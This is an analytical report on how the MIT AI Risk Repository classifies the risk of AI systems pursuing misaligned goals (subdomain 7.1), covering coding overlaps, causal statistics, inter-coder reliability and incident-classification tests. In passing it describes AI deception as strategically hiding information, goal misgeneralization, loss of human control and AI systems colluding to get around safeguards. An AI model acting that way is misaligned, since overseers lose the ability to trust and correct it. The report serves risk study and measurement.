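This works well for something like knowledge of how to build weapons, which a system can have without any aims, but it works badly for deception. Slattery and colleagues describe deception as intentionally producing false statements and strategically hiding information to stay credible. A system that does this already seems to be pursuing a goal, so almost any detailed statement about deceptive AI could go in either subdomain.

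PromptRiskDB lists the risk that misaligned models can "malfunction and cause harm" under 7.1, with Intent as Other. The risk could also fit 7.3, which covers failures of reliability, because a malfunction sounds like such a failure and the source lists the risk under technical vulnerabilities. The classification was apparently based more on the word "misaligned" than on "malfunction".

A CoinRun agent that falls into a pit because the level looks unfamiliar should go in 7.3, since it lacks robustness. An agent that runs skilfully to the wrong place should go in 7.1, because it has kept its abilities but has the wrong goal. But 7.3 also covers systems that can't reason well about moral questions, including those whose moral reasoning is "not aligned with human values". The team's example is a healthcare system that ranks patients efficiently but ignores justice. This system also fits the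 short definition of 7.1, because it acts in conflict with ethical standards. It fits better in 7.3, though, because the title of 7.1 refers to an AI's own goals, and this system has none and is just bad at part of its job.

The third row concerns "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which society can no longer constrain some advanced AI agents even when they are clearly causing harm. The source attributes these scenarios partly to pressure to delegate decisions to AI. This overlaps with 5.2, whose definition begins with delegating key decisions and whose longer description includes organisations that hand over control to AI systems to save money or keep up with competitors. PromptRiskDB nevertheless lists the row under 7.1, which makes more sense if the main point is that people can't stop the agents than if it is that people gave their control away. "Loss of control" on its own is weak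 evidence of misalignment, because people could also lose control of a system that has no goals and merely works badly.

### The results for 2024

Subdomain 7.1 held 8% of the risks in the 2024 database, the same share as unfair discrimination. Only 7.3 (lack of capability) held more, with 9%. Subdomain 7.1 appeared in 46% of the documents, the fifth-highest share after unfair discrimination, privacy, lack of capability, and cyberattacks and weapons.

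The two rankings differ because documents that mention misaligned goals tend to list several risks of that kind. The domain percentages add up to about 100, so they must be shares of the 706 statements with a domain code. 7.1 therefore had between 53 and 60 statements from 19 documents, or about three per document. Unfair discrimination had about two per document, and cyberattacks and weapons had fewer than two.

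The causal codes for 7.1 differ sharply from those for the database as a whole and for its neighbours:

| | 7.1 Own goals | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 7.3 Lack of capability | 5.2 Loss of agency | Whole database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Entity:** AI | 65% | 89% | 82% | 23% | 51% |
| Human | 9% | 6% | 9% | 27% | 34% |
| Other | 26% | 6% | 9% | 50% | 15% |
| **Intent:** Intentional | 46% | 72% | 9% | 18% | 35% |
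| Unintentional | 11% | 11% | 65% | 27% | 37% |
| Other | 43% | 17% | 25% | 55% | 27% |
| **Timing:** Pre-deployment | 28% | 11% | 13% | 0% | 10% |
| Post-deployment | 20% | 56% | 58% | 86% | 65% |
| Other | 52% | 33% | 29% | 14% | 24% |

Slattery and colleagues don't report how many rows the 7.1 percentages are based on, but the number must be 46. Their breakdown by Entity and Intent together splits the human-caused rows into groups of 2%, 4% and 2%. In a subdomain this small, those groups must contain one, two and one rows, or four in total. Two rows round to 4% and four rows round to 9% only if the total is 45, 46 or 47. Of these, only 46 can give the 65% of rows where AI is the Entity (30 of 46). With 46 rows, every other figure for 7.1 in the table also matches a whole number of rows.

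So between 7 and 14 of the rows in 7.1 are missing from its causal profile. They are presumably among the statements the team left without causal codes. If they were too vague to code, counting them as Other would reduce the intentional share from 46% to between 35% and 40%, close to the figure for the whole database. There are so few rows that changing the Entity of just one, Hagendorff's paragraph, to Other would lower the AI share from 65% to 63%.

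Of the 21 intentional rows in 7.1, 20 have AI as the Entity and one has humans. Elsewhere in the database, "intentional" usually refers to people. Intentional human acts after deployment account for 17% of all risks, and intentional acts by AI systems after deployment for only 4%. The 46% in 7.1 therefore refers almost entirely to systems that themselves pursue a harmful goal, rather than to people who deliberately build a misaligned system.

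Intent also separates 7.1 from 7.3 better than Entity does. Both subdomains are mostly about what AI systems do, but 65% of the risks in 7.3 are unintentional, compared with 11% in 7.1. That fits the distinction between a system that fails at its task and one that succeeds at the wrong task. But the separation is far from complete, because 11 of the 46 rows are coded Other for both Entity and Intent, meaning they are mixed or unclear about both what causes the risk and whether it is intended.

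Subdomain 7.1 differs most from the rest of the database in Timing. It has the highest share of pre-deployment rows of any subdomain, and more than half of its rows are coded Other. Slattery and colleagues infer from codes like these that such risks may occur several times during development and deployment. Some of the sources may well describe that, but Other also includes every source that gives no time, so the percentages can't show how many of them do.

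If the statements from Ji and Gabriel are typical, the high pre-deployment share partly results from how the coders read "timing". Both statements describe goals that form in training and cause problems in use. A company that filters the database for post-deployment risks, to find what could go wrong once its product is on the market, would see only 9 of the 46 rows, and goal misgeneralization would not be among them.

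## How reliable the coding is

One author extracted each risk statement and one author coded it, and the team has published no figure for how often a second coder would have chosen the same codes. The database had more than doubled in size by March 2026, when the journal *Patterns* published the project, but that version doesn't report the figure either. In it, Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate extraction and coding would reduce bias and error, and that they have not formally studied whether other people can apply the taxonomies reliably to new risks.

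The reported agreement figures, 91% and 100%, come from screening documents for inclusion, so they don't measure agreement on the codes. Three authors did the coding and discussed statements with the team "where relevant". Saeri alone assigned the original 777 statements to subdomains, so coders couldn't disagree about the definition of 7.1, but which statements were placed there depended on one person's view of what counts as a misaligned goal.

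### Measuring agreement between coders

To test the coding, two people would code the same statements separately, using the same definitions. The simplest result is percentage agreement, the share of statements to which they give the same code. This can look high by luck alone when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two coders would reach if they handed out codes at random in the same proportions:

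κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Here is an invented example. Ana and Ben each read the same 100 statements and decide which belong in 7.1:

| Invented numbers | Ben: 7.1 | Ben: elsewhere | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: 7.1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Ana: elsewhere | 3 | 89 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 94 of the 100 statements. But two people who each put eight statements into 7.1 at random would agree on about 85% (0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.853). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.59, which researchers usually call moderate.

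Each coder also put 8% of the statements in 7.1, which matches its published share in 2024, but they agreed on only five of the 11 statements that at least one of them put there. A category's share can therefore be stable even when coders disagree on roughly half of its statements. This matters to anyone who filters the database for 7.1, because they rely on which statements are in the category.

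A random sample of 100 rows would include only about seven from 7.1, too few for a good test. A better sample would include extra rows from 7.1 and from the subdomains that overlap with it, such as 7.2 on dangerous capabilities. High agreement still wouldn't prove the codes right, because two coders who both put every statement containing the word "misaligned" in 7.1 would agree with each other and make the same mistakes.

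In the 2026 data, the rows on loss of human agency (5.2) are spread over all nine combinations of Entity and Intent. Slattery and colleagues suggest that the literature on such risks is more contested, or that the risks are more complex. Inconsistent coding would produce the same pattern, and without a second coder there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

### Limits that a second coder would not remove

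Some of the database's weaknesses come from its sources. They rarely define "risk", and they mostly focus on language models rather than on AI agents or groups of interacting systems. The team included only English documents because it lacked the resources to find and translate others. The sources include work from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University and ByteDance, but only work available in English.

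The coding rules allow each statement only one subdomain, so the sizes of overlapping subdomains such as 7.1 and 7.2 depend partly on which one the coder chose when a statement fit both.

The Entity codes reflect how a source words a risk, not necessarily whom it blames. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from interactions between people and AI systems. They still suggest that regulators could address the 42% of risks attributed to AI systems with technical standards, and the 37% attributed to humans (38% in their tables) with training requirements. The codes are a weak basis for this suggestion, because how a risk is worded is a poor guide to who could prevent the harm. They also point out that many "AI risks" call for human action during design, development or governance.

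The percentages measure how often sources list a risk, not how likely or severe it is or how it affects other risks, so they don't rank the risks by danger. The order can also change depending on whether documents or risks are counted. In the 2026 version, competitive dynamics between developers appear in 21% of documents but make up 1% of the risks, while multi-agent risks appear in 7% of documents and make up 3%. AI welfare accounts for less than 1% of the risks, but the team thinks it deserves more attention.

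The team addresses doubts about the coding mainly by letting anyone check it. The database keeps each source's wording and page number, and users may copy the spreadsheet and recode it. They can also send feedback and suggest missing risks through a form on the website. The team logs and dates each update.

This works well for someone who wants to check particular rows. A company interested in misaligned goals could reread 7.1, which has only about 100 rows, in a day or so. Finding statements that belong in 7.1 but were coded elsewhere is much harder, because it requires reading the rest of the database. Corrections that arrive one at a time also don't provide an error rate.

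### From 777 risks to 1,725

| | August 2024 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 43 | 74 |
| Risk statements | 777 | 1,725 |
| Statements with a domain code | 706 (91%) | 1,506 (87%) |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Share of risks in 7.1 | 8% | 7% |
| Share of documents mentioning 7.1 | 46% | 49% |

The team found the new documents through recommendations from experts and the public, without repeating the database search. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it received 44 recommendations and included 22. From then until December 2025 it received 78 and included nine. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), published that December, gives a total of over 1,600 risks from 65 documents, which was the number of documents before the last nine were added. Only 21 of the 74 documents, or 28%, now come from the database search, which an outsider could rerun.

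The new documents contributed about 31 rows each, compared with 18 for the original ones, so long, detailed lists now carry more weight. The new rows were also harder to classify. Assuming the older codes stayed the same, 16% of the added rows have no domain code, compared with 9% of the originals. The newer sources may be vaguer, or the taxonomy may suit them less well because the team fitted it to the first 777 statements.

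The additional subdomain, 7.6, covers risks from AI systems that interact with one another. Such systems may fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude, for example by cooperating to get around safeguards. A statement about such collusion could also fit 7.1, since the systems are working against what people want. The team's account of developing the Domain Taxonomy stops at 23 subdomains, so it doesn't explain how 7.6 was added or whether anyone rechecked the older rows for it. None of the original 43 documents is marked for 7.6 in the team's table. Perhaps none discussed interacting systems, or perhaps their statements stayed in the subdomains Saeri first gave them.

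The definition of 7.1 is worded identically in both versions of the paper, so the website's change from "may result in" to "may result from" looks like a slip.

The causal codes within 7.1 have changed much more than its definition. The 2026 percentages fit a total of 99 rows, by the same arithmetic that gave 46 for 2024. If the team left the 2024 codes alone, subtraction gives the codes of the 53 added rows:

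| | 2024 (46 rows) | 2026 (99 rows) | Added rows (53) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Entity:** AI | 65% | 74% | 81% |
| Human | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Other | 26% | 18% | 11% |
| **Intent:** Intentional | 46% | 52% | 57% |
| Unintentional | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| Other | 43% | 34% | 26% |
| **Timing:** Pre-deployment | 28% | 18% | 9% |
| Post-deployment | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| Other | 52% | 48% | 45% |

The Timing codes changed the most. More of the original rows were coded Pre-deployment than Post-deployment, but among the added rows Post-deployment is almost five times as common as Pre-deployment. The newer documents may discuss systems already in use more often. The coders may also have changed how they read Timing. In 2024 they apparently recorded when a bad goal arises, at least for goal misgeneralization, and a coder who recorded when the harm occurs would choose Post-deployment more often. The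 team could settle this with little work by having one person recode a mix of old and new rows without knowing which were which.

### Tests on real incidents

The taxonomies have been tested to some extent on reports of real events, which are usually more concrete than the repository's headings. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Simon Mylius built the classifier, which the AI Incident Database's *scalable ai incident classification* describes as a proof of concept. The classifier's results have since appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report.

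According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The statement doesn't specify a taxonomy. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents by the Causal Taxonomy, domain, subdomain, severity of harm and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The reviewers then settled their disagreements, and the team compared eight language models' classifications with the resulting consensus.

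All eight models did better than the human baseline on the Causal Taxonomy, and most were close to it on domains. The leading models fell just short of it on subdomains. They did much worse on the EU risk levels until the team rewrote the instructions. After that, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the baseline on all five, but the test used the same ten incidents the team had used to improve the instructions.

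The pilot's ten incidents are a very small sample for judging 24 subdomains. The team points out that a single changed answer moves the agreement on subdomains by ten percentage points. Only two of the incidents were chosen to represent domain 7, so the pilot can't show whether people or models reliably recognise misaligned goals.

The baseline is also easier to reach than it sounds. In another invented example, two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and settle the other four by adopting each reviewer's answer on two. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight. A model that matches it on six equals the agreement between the two reviewers but does worse than either of them. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since the reviewers wrote the consensus themselves. Still, "comparable to the agreement between two experts" is a weaker claim than "as good as an expert". The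 reviewers' agreement on severity of harm was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

A group outside MIT has applied the taxonomies to many more incidents. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) assembled a dataset of AI incidents from news reports and had experts label 2,285 of them with the MIT taxonomies and the EU risk levels. Two experts labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.74, which suggests that trained people can apply categories like these fairly consistently.

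The kappa of 0.74 that Zhang and colleagues report is weaker evidence about the reliability of the Repository's own codes. A language model had suggested labels before their experts began, and starting from the same suggestions tends to increase agreement. They give only one kappa for the whole exercise, so agreement on subdomains could be well below 0.74. They also changed the task in ways that probably made it easier. Experts could give an incident several domain labels instead of choosing the most relevant one, and the eight causal types they used don't include an "Other" category.

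Their tests of language models show how much the choice of measure matters. The model they used to label the full dataset got Timing right 94% of the time, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed labels and wrong ones, was only 0.34 out of 1. This can happen when almost every incident has the same answer and the model does badly on the exceptions. Ana and Ben's 94% similarly came mostly from statements that obviously didn't belong in 7.1. On subdomains, the model scored 0.58 overall and 0.37 when every subdomain counted equally, so it probably did worse on the rarer ones.

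Neither project gives a good count of incidents involving misaligned goals. The AI Incident Database's automatic classification lists 261 incidents under domain 7, but that domain also covers unreliable and opaque systems. In RiskNet, the most common subdomain is lack of capability or robustness, with 20% of the total. Subdomain 7.1, which covers misaligned goals, isn't among the top six, so its share is at most 5.9%, the figure for privacy in sixth place.

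That ceiling is rough, given how poorly the model handled subdomains. It also can't be compared with the 49% of documents that mention 7.1, because many of those documents discuss what future systems might do. News reports also usually describe what a system did, and from that alone a coder may be unable to tell whether the system had the wrong goal or failed to achieve the right one.
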